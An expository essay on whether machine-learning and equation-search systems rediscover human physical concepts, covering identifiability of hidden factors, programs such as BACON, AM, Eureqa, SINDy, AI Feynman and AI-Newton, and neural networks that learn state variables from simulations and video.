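Stanford argues that theories can be underdetermined without having perfectly equivalent rivals. It is enough that, whenever scientists accept a theory, some very different one they have not thought of fits the existing evidence about as well. In his historical examples, the evidence available to Aristotelians also supported Descartes's mechanics, the evidence available to Cartesians also supported Newton's, and the evidence available to Newtonians also supported the theories that replaced Newton's. He thinks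 scientists failed to conceive of the later theories, rather than considering and rejecting them, and that scientists today are probably in the same position.

Critics answer that even if individual scientists lack imagination, the scientific community as a whole may not. In *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, Ruhmkorff (2011) argues that two replies to this criticism are inadequate and that Stanford has not provided evidence that today's theories have plausible rivals of this kind.

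If Stanford is right, a machine that searches more widely than people do might well find a theory they have missed. However, people eventually thought of every alternative in his historical record and taught it to students. The record is therefore evidence for alien concepts that people can learn, but it contains no examples of concepts that they can't.

### Hidden factors that data cannot identify

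The mathematical version of the problem starts from the common assumption that a few independent factors produced the data through an unknown function. Suppose a program draws pictures of grey discs. It picks a size *z*₁ and a brightness *z*₂ independently, each from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, so 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average. A learner sees only the pictures. The factors are identifiable if unlimited pictures would be enough to work them out.

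Now suppose a second program uses a different pair of numbers, which come from rotating the first pair through an angle θ:

*w*₁ = *z*₁ cos θ − *z*₂ sin θ

*w*₂ = *z*₁ sin θ + *z*₂ cos θ

The probability density of the original pair is exp(−(*z*₁² + *z*₂²)/2)/2π, which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotation leaves that distance unchanged, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ have the same density and are also independent. With a rotation of 45 degrees, a disc with *z*₁ = *z*₂ = 1 has *w*₁ = 0 and *w*₂ = 1.41. The second program picks *w*₁ and *w*₂, rotates them back and draws the disc. One program works with size and brightness and the other with blends of the two, but both produce each picture equally often, so nobody could tell from any number of pictures which program drew them.

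A linear probe could still recover size from the rotated pair, but the angle can vary from point to point. Suppose each point turns through an angle, in radians, equal to the square of its distance from the origin. The distribution again stays the same, but the best linear probe for size would account for only 4 per cent of the variation in size.

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains that when the mixing is linear, meaning that each observation is a weighted sum of the factors, the factors are identifiable unless they follow a bell curve. This is the basis of independent component analysis (ICA). For example, two independent factors spread evenly between −1 and 1 fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond. Near the diamond's tips, one coordinate is large and the other must be close to zero,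 so the rotated variables are not independent.

For nonlinear mixing, Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved in 1999 that independence is not enough to identify the original factors, whatever their distribution. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes their construction, which turns any two observed variables into an independent pair. Given people's heights and weights, for example, it keeps height and replaces each weight with its percentile among people of the same height. These percentiles are spread evenly at every height, so they are independent of height, whatever factors determine body size. Keeping weight and replacing height would give a different pair that is also independent.

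This result later reappeared in machine learning. In the late 2010s, many researchers hoped that networks would learn "disentangled" representations from unlabelled images, with one internal number for each meaningful factor. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that this is impossible in general. For any independent continuous factors, there are infinitely many alternative sets with the same distribution in which each factor depends on all the original ones. One can build such a set by stretching each original factor so that its values follow a bell curve, rotating the factors together, and then undoing the stretch.

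They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods and 50 random starting points on seven sets of images of simple shapes and objects. The starting point and the training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and they could not pick out the good models without labels. These networks were small by later standards, so the experiments are weak evidence about larger systems trained on richer data. The theorem applies at any scale, but it is about arbitrary data, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) acknowledges that real data may have structure that leads some models to the true factors.

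### Conditions that make the factors recoverable

Later theorems specify what kind of structure would be enough. The table shows how four kinds of extra information would rule out the 45-degree rotation of the discs.

| Extra information | Example | Why the rotated pair fails |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | In one labelled batch, size has a standard deviation of 2 and brightness of 1 | Within the batch, the rotated variables have a correlation of 0.6 |
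| Time | Between frames of a film, size has a correlation of 0.9 with its previous value and brightness 0.1 | Each rotated variable has a correlation of 0.4 with the other's next value |
| Interventions | Someone changes the brightness and nothing else | Both rotated variables change |
| Sparsity | One measurement depends on size alone | The measurement depends on both rotated variables |

The general theorems must also exclude every nonlinear alternative, so they need stronger assumptions. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) describes the most common approach, which relies on an auxiliary variable such as a time index or an experimental condition. The factors must be independent once this variable is known, and their distributions must vary enough as it changes. In physics, the variable can be as simple as a record of which trajectories came from the same physical system,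 which is what *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* (2026) uses.

Sparsity means that each observation depends on only a few factors. *Nonlinear multi-study sparse factor analysis* (2026) relies on "anchor features", measurements that each depend on a single factor, and proves that they also reveal the number of factors, which many earlier methods needed in advance. *Identification of Nonlinear and Dependent Latent Factor Structure through Clique Search* (2026) works out which factors affect which measurements, and a neural network can then use that map to learn the mixing function. It cites Jiang and Aragam (2023), who used data from interventions to recover a similar map and narrow down the causal relations among the factors. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) tries to avoid both auxiliary variables and strict sparsity by requiring that the factors influence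 the observations in sufficiently different ways.

Even the strongest of these results usually leave open the order of the factors and an invertible transformation of each one. For example, a learner could store the cube of brightness first and size second. This is a small obstacle for people because they could recognise brightness from a graph. The guarantees are also easiest to prove for unlimited data. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) addresses how many examples are needed.

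### Which biases learners share with people

A theorem of this kind recovers the true factors only if the data were generated as it assumes, and sometimes two familiar descriptions both fit that assumption. Suppose an experimenter picks the starting position and velocity of the frictionless oscillator independently from the same bell curve. On a plot of position against velocity, energy depends only on a point's distance from the origin, and phase only on its direction. The points are equally dense in every direction, so energy and phase are independent too. Independence alone therefore gives a learner no basis for choosing between position and velocity on the one hand and energy and phase on the other.

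Preferences other than predictive accuracy would determine which variables a learner uses. A learner that favoured the shortest law of motion would use energy and phase, while one that favoured variables close to what a camera records would use position. People use both sets of variables because they have both preferences.

Data alone therefore do not determine a learner's concepts. A system will arrive at human concepts only if its inductive biases resemble people's in relevant ways. Some resemblance is likely, because any system that observes events in sequence can use their order, and short descriptions reduce the work for both brains and networks. But a network can track thousands of variables at once, so it has less need than a person to rely on only a few. Only experiments on trained systems can show how far the shared biases outweigh the ones that differ.

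## Programs that search for equations in tables of data

Symbolic regression offers the oldest evidence on whether machines arrive at human concepts. Programmers write down its inductive bias as search rules, lists of permitted functions and scoring methods. Readers can therefore inspect the bias as directly as the formulas, and check how much of a rediscovered law came from the data and how much from the program.

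### BACON and Kepler's third law

Pat Langley developed the BACON programs at Carnegie Mellon University with Gary Bradshaw and the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. Simon, Langley and Bradshaw (1981), in *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*, used the programs to argue that discovery requires no mental abilities beyond those people use to solve ordinary puzzles. The version they describe, BACON.4, searches a table of measurements for a quantity that stays constant. If two columns rise together, the program computes their ratio. If one rises as the other falls, it computes their product. The program adds each result as a new column, which it treats like a measurement and can combine with other columns.

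Kepler's third law relates a planet's average distance from the Sun, *D*, to the time it takes to complete an orbit, *P*. The table uses modern values, with *D* in multiples of the Earth's distance and *P* in years.

| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.438 | 2.280 | 1.000 |

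*D* and *P* rise together, so BACON computes *D*/*P*. This ratio falls as *D* rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets *D*²/*P*. The new column rises as *D*/*P* falls, so BACON multiplies those two and gets *D*³/*P*², which is the same for all three planets to within 0.05 per cent. Kepler's law states that this quantity is constant. Simon and colleagues obtained the law from six planets, Mercury to Saturn. *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* (Langley, 1979) reports that an earlier version had recovered forms of the ideal gas law, Coulomb's law, Ohm's law and Galileo's law of the pendulum.

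BACON.4 can also introduce a quantity that is not among the measurements. Suppose an experimenter puts a stretched spring between two blocks, releases them and records how fast each accelerates. Block A always accelerates 1.2 times as fast as block B, and 0.8 times as fast as block C. BACON.4 assigns the values 1.2 to B and 0.8 to C as properties of the blocks. When the experimenter pairs B with C, the ratio of B's acceleration to C's is 0.667, which is 0.8 divided by 1.2. The property is mass, in units of block A's mass. Ten blocks form 45 pairs, so a table of ratios needs 45 numbers, while a list of masses needs ten. Introducing mass would therefore suit any learner that favours compact descriptions, even if its methods are unlike a physicist's.

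People given the same task behave much as the program does. Qin and Simon (1990), in *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, gave 14 students the planetary distances and periods without telling them what the numbers were. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close. They searched mainly among possible functions, with rules of thumb similar to BACON's. The experiment supports BACON as a model of human reasoning, but it is weak evidence that the data alone lead to the law, because the program and the students shared a method and most of the students still missed the answer.

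### Who chose the variables

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, objected that BACON skips the hardest part of discovery, making sense of a confusing mass of information. Kepler had many kinds of data and many ways to interpret them, whereas BACON received two tidy columns. Harkness, in *Salient Sentence Summary*, quotes their conclusion that the program works only in a world of "hand-picked, pre-structured data". *Artificial intelligence for science* (2024) raises the same objection to current systems and adds the example of STAHLp, a chemistry program from the same tradition. STAHLp's designers included only relevant data and organised them so that the program's rules would easily extract the right answer.

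The historian of science Albrecht Heeffer tested the objection on two of BACON's successes. The first version of the program found Kepler's law from three imaginary planets, with distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27. In *Models of Scientific Discovery*, Heeffer points out that the formula *P* = 11*D*²/60 + 17*D*/12 − 6/10 fits these numbers just as exactly. For a planet at distance 16, Kepler's law gives a period of 64 and the rival formula gives 69. BACON's rules built products and ratios, so they led to Kepler's law and never to the rival, even though the data supported both equally.

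More data would have ruled out this rival formula. A quadratic curve fitted to the Earth, Mars and Jupiter predicts a period of 32.2 years for Saturn, but the true period is 29.5 years. However, data from extra planets can only be used to reject formulas, and the rules still determine which formulas the program considers.

Heeffer's other case is refraction, the bending of light as it passes from one material into another. Snell's law states a constant ratio between the sine of the angle at which light arrives and the sine of the angle at which it leaves. BACON.4 received the sines instead of the angles, so the hardest step was already done. For many centuries the standard data were tables of angles from the ancient astronomer Ptolemy, and Heeffer found that these fit a different law perfectly. If *n* is the angle of arrival in tens of degrees, the table for air and water gives the angle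 at which light leaves as (33*n* − *n*²)/4 degrees. For light arriving at 80 degrees, this is 50 degrees, while Snell's law gives about 47.6.

The fit is perfect because someone had adjusted the table so that each step was half a degree smaller than the one before. Kepler noticed the same pattern in a medieval version. A program that searched the historical data would have found a simple, exact but false law, because the data had been adjusted to match an ancient belief about how such tables should look. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist Collins similarly argues that scientists have to agree on what counts as data before a computer can look for patterns in them.

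Simon and his collaborators had conceded part of this in advance. In 1981 they accepted that, until such a program made a substantial new discovery, critics could say that its programmers had implicitly supplied the knowledge. They knew of no formal way to settle the charge, but said they had inspected BACON and found it reasonably free of assumptions made to fit the answer. In *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation* (1983), Bradshaw, Langley and Simon acknowledged that they had debugged the early versions mainly on data for Kepler's, Ohm's and Snell's laws.

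Their better evidence was a law they had not originally built the program to find. In the eighteenth century, Joseph Black worked out that the final temperature of a mixture of two substances is the average of their starting temperatures, each weighted by the substance's mass times its specific heat, a number that differs from one substance to another. BACON introduced specific heat by the same rule it had used to introduce mass. Bradshaw and colleagues also described a variant that would start by assuming that total heat stays the same. They wrote that this assumption leaves almost no search to do and makes it hard to see why able scientists had taken decades to find the law.

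Simon (1987), in *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, compared the need for suitable data to a rabbit stew recipe that begins with catching the rabbit. In *What is a Systematic Method of Scientific Discovery?* (1995), he maintained that BACON had started from the same conditions as the original discoverers. Heeffer's evidence contradicts this for refraction. Simon also suggested that scientists find a good way to represent a problem by another search of the same kind, and that major discoveries often have to wait until they do. Chalmers and colleagues had already rejected a similar separation between representing a problem and solving it, arguing that no separate module could prepare the representation because perceiving a situation and reasoning about it are inseparable.

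Bridewell (2010), in *Two Kinds of Knowledge in Scientific Discovery*, answers the charge of hindsight differently, noting that later programs made new discoveries as well as repeating old ones. This is a good defence of the programs as scientific tools, but it doesn't help much with the question of shared concepts, because a program can find a new law in variables that people chose. BACON's record supports the claim that a learner that starts with human variables and prefers simple algebra will often reach human laws.

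### AM and the language of its concepts

Douglas Lenat's program AM, from the mid-1970s, looked for interesting mathematical concepts without a table of measurements or a particular problem to solve. According to Simon and colleagues, it started with about 115 concepts from elementary set theory, such as set and union, and hundreds of rules for creating new concepts and judging how interesting they were. For instance, if examples of a concept were very easy to find, AM made the concept narrower.

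After about an hour of computing, AM had reached the natural numbers and the four operations of arithmetic. It examined numbers by how many divisors they had, singled out those with exactly two (the primes), and conjectured that every number is a unique product of primes. It also reached Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It then examined numbers with unusually many divisors. This idea seemed new at first, but the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had already studied such numbers.

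The list may be weaker evidence for convergence than it looks, even though nobody had told AM about numbers. In *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown later traced much of AM's success to the programming language Lisp. AM stored each concept as a short Lisp program and made new concepts by slightly changing these programs. Lisp is so close to mathematics that a small change to a mathematical definition often produced another meaningful one.

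AM arrived at numbers this way. A Lisp program can test whether two lists are equal by comparing their first elements and then applying the same test to the rest. If AM deletes the comparison of first elements, the remaining program tests only whether the lists have the same length, and lists of the same length share a number. In a language that stored lists differently, AM might have needed many changes to reach the same idea, with meaningless programs in between. Lenat and Brown's diagnosis implies that the notation a system uses for its concepts can make human ones easy to reach, even if no individual concept is built in.

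### Physics inside a scoring rule

In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson reported a program that seemed to need much less help. For *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, they tracked the motion of real oscillators and pendulums, including a chaotic double pendulum. Their program, later sold as Eureqa, started with random formulas, altered and recombined the better ones, and repeated this over many generations. It produced expressions for energy and momentum, and Schmidt and Lipson wrote that it had no prior knowledge of physics.

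A search for constant quantities has to avoid useless answers such as sin²θ + cos²θ, which equals 1 for any angle, whether or not it comes from a pendulum. Schmidt and Lipson therefore scored each formula by whether its derivatives correctly predicted how the measured variables change relative to one another. For example, when the oscillator from the first section has a position of 3 and a velocity of 4, its position is changing at a rate of 4 and its velocity at a rate of −3, so position changes by −4/3 per unit change in velocity. Energy, (*x*² + *v*²)/2, rises by 3 per unit of position and by 4 per unit of velocity. For energy to stay constant, position must therefore change by −4/3 per unit of velocity, which matches the oscillator's motion, so the formula passes. The useless expression fails because its derivatives are all zero and so predict no relationship between the variables.

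With only two variables, this test relies on calculus, not physics, but that is not true of systems with more variables. Two blocks joined by a spring, for example, have two positions and two momenta. A quantity is conserved if the effects of changes in all four variables add up to zero, but a score that compares each position with its own momentum requires the effects to cancel within each pair. Energy meets this requirement because of Hamilton's equations, which use the energy formula to determine how each position and its momentum change. A program with this score would find energy but reject total momentum, which is conserved but doesn't cancel within each pair, because one block gains momentum only as the other loses it.

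Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer published the general criticism in 2012. They showed that Schmidt and Lipson's scoring rule implicitly contained Hamilton's equations where the program found energy functions, and Newton's second law where it found Lagrangians, which for these systems are kinetic energy minus potential energy. A Lagrangian's derivative with respect to velocity is momentum, *mv*, and its derivative with respect to position is force, *F*. A rule that requires the ratio of these derivatives, *mv*/*F*, to match the ratio of velocity to acceleration, *v*/*a*, therefore requires *F* = *ma*.

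The program still had to find the particular formula for each device. But it worked within classical mechanics from the start, so its success cannot show that a learner without mechanics would arrive at the concept of energy. The assumption was hard to see because nobody had typed in Newton's law. It was only discovered three years later, when a mathematical analysis showed that the score contained the law.

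### Candidate libraries and tests for symmetry

In other methods, the assumptions are explicit. Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz introduced SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics) in *Discovering governing equations from data by sparse identification of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2016). The user supplies measurements over time and a library of candidate functions, such as powers, products and sines. The program estimates how fast each variable changes and fits that rate with a weighted sum of the library functions. It then sets the small weights to zero, fits the rest again and repeats until only a few terms remain. Brunton and colleagues recovered the Lorenz equations, which describe a chaotic system, and a compact model of fluid flowing past a cylinder.

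For the oscillator, a library of 1, *x*, *v*, *x*², *xv* and *v*² gives 12 weights, six for each variable's rate of change. Only two are nonzero in the resulting law, in which *x* changes at rate *v* and *v* at rate −*x*. If the user supplies energy and phase instead, a library of the same size gives one nonzero weight, the constant rate at which the phase changes. The scrambled variables *a* and *b* need terms up to the fifth power, so the library has 21 functions and 42 weights, five of them nonzero. With clean data from several starting points, SINDy could find a correct and fairly short law in all three cases. But if the user supplied the scrambled variables, nothing in the output would suggest that better ones existed.

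Choosing the variables that give the shortest law would again lead to energy and phase, but basic SINDy does not compare sets of variables. Researchers who want a machine to choose the variables usually use neural networks, and sometimes extract a formula from the trained network.

Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark built more physics into the search. Their *AI Feynman* (2020) relies on the consistent units, symmetry and separable parts that physics formulas often have. The program first trains a neural network to imitate the unknown formula, so that it can estimate the output for input combinations missing from the data table. It then tests the network for symmetry and separable parts. If adding the same amount to two variables never changes the output, the program replaces them with a single variable, their difference. If the output splits into a sum or product of parts that share no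 variables, the program solves each part separately.

Newton's law of gravitation shows how much this simplifies the problem. The force between two bodies depends on nine quantities: the gravitational constant, two masses and six coordinates. Matching units reduces these to six ratios without units, such as one mass divided by the other. Two symmetry tests then replace four coordinate ratios with two differences, which leaves four variables. A separability test splits off the mass ratio, leaving the reciprocal of a quadratic in three variables, which a polynomial-fitting routine can find.

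Udrescu and Tegmark tried the program on 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. It found all 100, while Eureqa found 71. On a harder set of 20 equations from other textbooks, it found 90 per cent, while the best earlier software found 15 per cent. The researchers generated the data from the formulas, so these scores measure how well the programs recover textbook formulas from textbook variables.

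The tests' success may still reflect something about the world. Moving an entire experiment a metre to the left makes no difference to gravity, so any learner could exploit that fact. Separability depends more on the choice of variables. The oscillator's energy is the sum of a part containing only *x* and a part containing only *v*, but in the scrambled variables it becomes ((*a* − *b*³)² + *b*²)/2, which does not separate. AI Feynman's tests therefore work best on data recorded in variables that physicists chose because they make laws simple.

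### A system that defines mass and energy itself

The most direct response to Chalmers and colleagues is to withhold the concepts and see whether a program invents them. *AI-Newton* (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) did this for classical mechanics. It used 46 simulated experiments, ranging from single balls in free motion to planets in orbit and chains of balls and springs on a slope, with random measurement errors added. For each experiment, the program received the objects involved, the geometry, the experimental settings, and positions and times, but not velocity, mass, force or energy.

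AI-Newton repeatedly picks an experiment and a few of the concepts it has so far, and searches for a relation among them. If it finds a quantity that stays constant in one experiment, it stores that quantity as a new concept to try in others. If a law that holds in several experiments fails in the current one, it tries to repair the law by adding simple terms. The system found that balls in elastic collisions conserve what physicists call kinetic energy. This law failed when springs were present, so the system added a term for the springs, which is elastic potential energy. It then added terms for gravity, which completed the law of energy conservation.

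In one experiment, AI-Newton defined a ball's mass as the amount a fixed spring stretches when the ball hangs from it. In other runs, it used the frequency at which a ball oscillates on a spring. Physicists call the first quantity gravitational mass and the second inertial mass, and have long considered their equality notable. AI-Newton detected that the two values agreed and kept only one.

An average run, limited to 1,200 attempts, produced about 90 concepts and 50 general laws, including energy conservation and Newton's second law, which differed from the textbook versions by a factor of two. The order of discovery varied widely between runs, and the main laws still appeared when Fang and colleagues removed some experiments at random, so the result does not depend on one particular order of discovery. It also goes further than BACON's, because the same concepts had to work across dozens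 of experiments. Fang and colleagues tracked when key concepts such as mass and kinetic energy appeared in ten tests, but that analysis does not show whether the other concepts include useful quantities that no textbook mentions.

All the runs also used the same description language, which already had much of mechanics built into it. The language has categories for balls, springs and planes, so the system never had to work out what the objects were. It allows algebra and differentiation, so the system can get velocity by differentiating position once and acceleration by differentiating it twice. It also has a category called "intrinsic" for quantities that depend only on the object, not on what it is doing. Mass and spring stiffness fit this category exactly, as they fitted the equivalent rule in BACON four decades earlier.

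AI-Newton's language has no vectors, so the program found Newton's second law separately for each direction in space, where a physicist would write a single equation. Fang and colleagues note that inertia and the principles of quantum mechanics are hard to write as purely mathematical expressions, and they propose adding natural language. Recent equation-search programs already use language models to suggest formulas. This widens the range of ideas, but the model may simply have memorised the law.

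A fairer test of convergence would keep the same experiments but change the language the program uses to describe them. A program with no category for intrinsic quantities, for example, could still predict collisions from the ratio of accelerations for each pair of balls, as BACON did before it introduced mass. It would need far more numbers, but that might not be a problem for a program with enough memory.

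## Small neural networks that must choose their own variables

A neural network can work without the description languages that helped BACON and AI-Newton. Researchers can give it observations of a system that physicists already understand, let it find its own variables, and compare those with the variables in textbooks. The network's structure, its training objective and the way the researchers generate the data can still help it.

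### What SciNet stored

SciNet, the network from the first section, has a few latent variables that need to hold only enough information to answer questions, such as where a pendulum will be at a given time. An ordinary autoencoder must instead rebuild its whole input, including details that don't affect the future. Iten and colleagues proved that, with a smooth decoder, SciNet needs at least as many latent variables as there are independent quantities that determine the answers. Without smoothness, a single variable could hold two quantities, for example by alternating their digits.

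A penalty encourages each latent variable to hold a separate quantity. For each variable, the encoder produces a mean μ and a spread σ, and the decoder receives a random draw from the normal distribution they define. Training adds β(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)/2 to the prediction error, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, but the draw is then pure noise. A variable that marks a value precisely, with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1, adds 2.3β, so it lowers the total only if it reduces the prediction error by more than that. The average penalty also rises if the variables depend on one another.

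In one experiment, the network had three latent variables and received 50 positions of a simulated damped pendulum. One variable tracked the damping almost linearly, another tracked the stiffness that sets the frequency, and the third stayed nearly constant. The typical prediction error was below 2 per cent of the amplitude. The variables match human concepts, but the set-up favoured the match. Iten and colleagues varied only damping and stiffness, and they acknowledge that the textbook variables emerged under the assumption of uncorrelated sampling. It is also hard to tell whether the network stored stiffness or frequency, because the frequency is close to the square root of the stiffness and the two have a correlation of 0.999 over the range they used.

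In another experiment, a free particle hit a particle on a rotating rod. The network's one latent variable stored the total angular momentum. The question included the free particle's path after the collision. Given that path, the rod's motion depends on earlier events only through the total angular momentum, so any single number sufficient for the task had to be that total or a relabelling of it.

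For one and two qubits, the simplest quantum systems, the error dropped once the network had two and six latent variables respectively, the same numbers of parameters that quantum theory needs. The learned variables were difficult to interpret, so this result concerns only how many the network needed. Iten and colleagues report that SciNet worked on every example they tried, so they did not leave out failures.

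In one example, a neural network received the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and had to predict them week by week. It stored two weighted sums of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun, although the data contained only angles seen from Earth.

Iten and colleagues had limited the network to two latent variables and required each to change by a constant amount every week. Mars's direction from Earth cannot meet that requirement, because Mars sometimes appears to slow down and move backwards. The directions of Earth and Mars from the Sun do meet it, because the simulation used circular orbits and both planets advance steadily. The data already included the Sun's direction from Earth, which always differs by 180 degrees from Earth's direction from the Sun, so the network only had to find Mars's direction from the Sun.

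The two angles are also compatible with either the Sun or the Earth being at the centre. In a simplified version of Ptolemy's system, Mars moves around a small circle whose centre moves around the Earth on a larger one. If the orbits are circular, the angle on the large circle equals Mars's direction as seen from the Sun, and the angle on the small circle equals the Sun's direction as seen from Earth. A follower of Ptolemy could therefore use the same two numbers as Copernicus, just as believers in impetus and in momentum could use the same formula.

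### Gravity, waves and spin

Few systems have variables that change by a constant amount at each step. In *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning*, Li, Gu and Wu (2024) replaced the rule of constant change with a network that computes how fast each latent variable changes, so they only had to assume that the variables obey some differential equation. They tried several numbers of latent variables and kept the smallest number that did not make the predictions much worse.

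| Simulated system | Data | Variables kept | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth and Mars | Directions seen from Earth | 2 | Mixtures of the two Sun-centred angles |
| Body moving under gravity | Distance from the central mass | 2 | Mixtures of distance and its rate of change |
| Quantum particle | Probability density at each position | 2 | Mixtures of the wave function and its slope |
| Silver atom in a uniform magnetic field | Total probability density | 4 | Mixtures of two wave functions, one for each spin state, and their slopes |

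The planet example no longer needed the constant-step rule, because the network learned that both variables change at a constant rate. The silver atom example refers to a 1922 experiment in which an uneven magnetic field split a beam of silver atoms in two, revealing what physicists later called spin. A uniform field does not split the beam, but the network still needed enough variables for both spin states.

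The quantum particle is the most informative case, because the data contained the density, ψ², but not the wave function, ψ. The wave function and its slope determine what comes next. The density and its slope, which a network might have used instead, do not, because both are zero wherever the wave crosses zero, however steeply it crosses. This is evidence that a problem can favour particular variables whoever is solving it. But the test was easy, because Li and colleagues supplied the potential energy at every point and started every wave with the same value and slope. Their waves also had only real values, so the network never had to represent the complex phase of a general quantum state.

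In all four cases, the network stored weighted sums of the textbook quantities. A person can undo these sums with simple algebra, and they are much closer to human physics than the scrambled oscillator. To separate the quantities, Li and colleagues assumed that the equations were second-order, like most equations in physics. This worked for gravity and for the quantum particle but not for spin.

### Counting the variables in a video

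These networks all received clean measurements, such as angles and distances. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2021), Chen, Huang and colleagues, including Hod Lipson, gave theirs only video. They wanted to know how many numbers are needed to fully describe a moving system's state, and what those numbers, called state variables, might be.

Chen and colleagues first trained a network to predict the next two frames from the current two, since a single frame does not show speed. The network's latent vector had far more numbers than the system had variables. Shrinking the vector directly did not work, because the predictions became inaccurate well before it reached the right size. They therefore treated each latent vector as a point in space and estimated the dimension of the surface on which the points lay.

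The estimate relies on counting neighbours. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius around a point takes in about four times as many neighbours, and in a four-dimensional space it takes in about 16 times as many. In general, the number within a distance *r* grows as *r*^*d*, where *d* is the dimension. If *T*ⱼ is the distance to the *j*th nearest neighbour, the estimate at one point is

*d* ≈ (*k* − 2) / Σ ln(*T*ₖ/*T*ⱼ),

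where the sum covers the *k* − 1 neighbours closer than the *k*th. Averaging over all points gives the estimate for the system. A second autoencoder, with exactly that many latent variables, then compresses the vectors further.

A double pendulum has four state variables, the angle and angular velocity of each arm. The program's raw estimate was 4.7, according to Columbia Engineering (2022), where the team worked. In the paper, Chen and colleagues rounded their estimates to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs. This gives 4, whereas ordinary rounding would give 5, so the count depended partly on knowledge of mechanics. However, *Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality* (2026) also reports about four, using a different estimator on the same videos.

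The method is less reliable for other systems. In *Aligning AI-driven Discovery with Human Intuition* (2024), Zhang, Goldfeder and Lipson reran it and compared it with their own version, which favours smoothly changing variables.

| System | Known number | First report | Re-run | Smooth version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum | 4 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Elastic double pendulum | 6 | 6 (rounded) | 4.5 | 6.0 |
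| Inflatable "air dancer" | Unknown | 8 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Lava lamp | Unknown | 8 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Fireplace flames | Unknown | 24 | 10.4 | 8.0 |

The highest estimate for the flames is three times the lowest. The estimates disagree most for systems that nobody has described with a small set of variables, where a count would be most useful.

The team then tried to identify the double pendulum's four variables. Columbia Engineering reports that two of them loosely corresponded to the angles of the arms. The researchers compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations, but found no good match. Each time they restarted the program, it found the same number of variables, but the variables were different.

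The variables still contained much of the familiar information. Chen and colleagues trained another small network to recover the textbook quantities from all four variables together. It recovered the angles to within about 10 degrees and the angular velocities to within about 90 and 130 degrees per second. The network had five layers and learned from labelled examples, so it may itself have done much to separate these quantities. Even so, the result suggests familiar physics in unfamiliar coordinates (the second of the four outcomes in the first section) more than a new concept.

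Zhang and colleagues traced much of the unfamiliarity to the training objective, which did not reward one set of coordinates over another. This is another instance of the identifiability problem. The original variables jumped from one moment to the next, while angles and velocities change smoothly. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) likewise describes the variables learned without smoothness constraints as forming a highly disorganised space.

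Zhang and colleagues therefore penalised rapid changes and trained a second network at the same time to predict how the variables evolve. Symbolic regression could then express the new variables in terms of the angles. For the double pendulum, the average squared error of the fitted formulas was 0.007, compared with 0.26 for the original variables. But the information that the variables shared with the textbook quantities hardly rose, from 1.35 to 1.39 on the researchers' measure. The smoothness penalty mostly rearranged information that was already there. It contained no facts about pendulums, but Zhang and colleagues chose it because human variables tend to be smooth. The result was still unlike a textbook's. For a single pendulum at angle θ, one variable was

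(0.27 − 0.15 sin(θ + 1.48)) sin(2θ − 0.9) − 0.74 sin θ − 0.26.

Anyone can calculate this expression, but it offers little insight into a pendulum.

A simple law of motion may not reveal what a variable means either. *Discovering interpretable low-dimensional dynamics using maximum entropy* (2026) gives the example of a spreading cloud of particles. A program might find a latent variable *Z* that changes at a rate proportional to −*Z*². The equation is short, but someone would need to know more about the system to recognise *Z* as one divided by the cloud's variance. To address this, the paper's method learns a second formula at the same time, which links each latent variable to something measurable, such as position.

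### Forces inside graph networks

Another way to make a network's variables recognisable is to build the network like a physical theory. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) used graph networks, which represent each object as a node and each pair of objects as a connection. For each pair, a small network called the edge function computes a list of numbers called a message. The graph network adds up the messages arriving at each object, and a second small network turns the sum into an acceleration. This follows the structure of Newton's mechanics, in which the forces between pairs add up to a net force on each object, and dividing by its mass gives its acceleration.

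Cranmer and colleagues trained these networks on simulations of four or eight particles under several force laws, then checked whether the messages matched the true forces. When each message had 100 numbers, the forces explained less than 4 per cent of the variation in the most active numbers. When each message had only as many numbers as space had dimensions, the forces explained at least 94 per cent. A penalty on large messages worked about as well in six of eight simulations but failed in the two with electric charges, where the forces explained less than 1 per cent.

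The addition step helps explain the match. Two neighbours that pull in the same direction with forces of 1 and 2 have a combined pull of 3. If the messages were the cubes of the forces, they would add up to 9, the same as the message from a single neighbour pulling with a force of about 2.08. The second network would receive the same input in both cases, although they require different accelerations. Compact messages that add up correctly must therefore be the forces themselves or simple mixtures of them. Messages of 100 numbers leave room for many other arrangements.

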